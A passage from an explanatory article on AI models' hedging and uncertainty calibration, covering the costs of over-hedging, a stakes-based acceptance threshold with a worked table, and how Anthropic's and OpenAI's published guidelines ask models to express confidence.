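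The experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that well-placed hedges can help readers, but neither study tested a model trained to calibrate its wording.

### The costs of hedging

Even a perfectly calibrated hedge can lead people to reject right answers, because if a model hedges when it is 70% sure, seven in ten of its hedged answers are right. The sentence expressing doubt in Sun and colleagues' study seems to have had this effect, and first-person hedges and two-sided arguments carry the same risk.

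How sure a reader needs to be before accepting an answer depends on the stakes. Suppose accepting a right answer gains *G*, accepting a wrong one loses *L*, and rejecting an answer gains and loses nothing. A reader should accept an answer if the chance that it is right is above L ÷ (L + G). If the gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 50%, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth accepting. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%, and the same answer needs checking. Stating the chance as "70%" rather than "probably" lets a reader compare it with either threshold without guessing what the word means.

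Hedges also lose their value if a model uses them too often. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a reader checks every hedged answer:

| Hedging habit | Answers hedged | Errors among them | Checks for each error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 20 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Nearly everything | 90 | 19 | 4.7 |

If an AI hedges nearly every answer, readers who check every hedged answer will catch more errors, but few people would check 90 answers in 100. Someone who ignored the hedges would catch none of the errors. Each person in the experiments on hedging saw a few dozen answers at most, so the experiments can't establish how soon regular users would start ignoring hedges.

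### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The second request is close to faithful calibration. A model could meet it while firmly holding a misconception, so the first request matters too. Anthropic also says that Claude's reasoning may be exploratory but should lead into the final response and reflect the real reasons for it. A trace can therefore contain "maybe" and "wait", but its conclusion shouldn't sound more certain than the reasoning justifies.

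In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does, and to take particular care when the stakes are high. This fits the threshold calculation above, since a 30% chance of error matters for a drug dose but hardly matters for a film recommendation. To follow the rule, a model needs to judge both its own reliability and what the user has at stake, but the calibration rewards described here train it only to judge its reliability.
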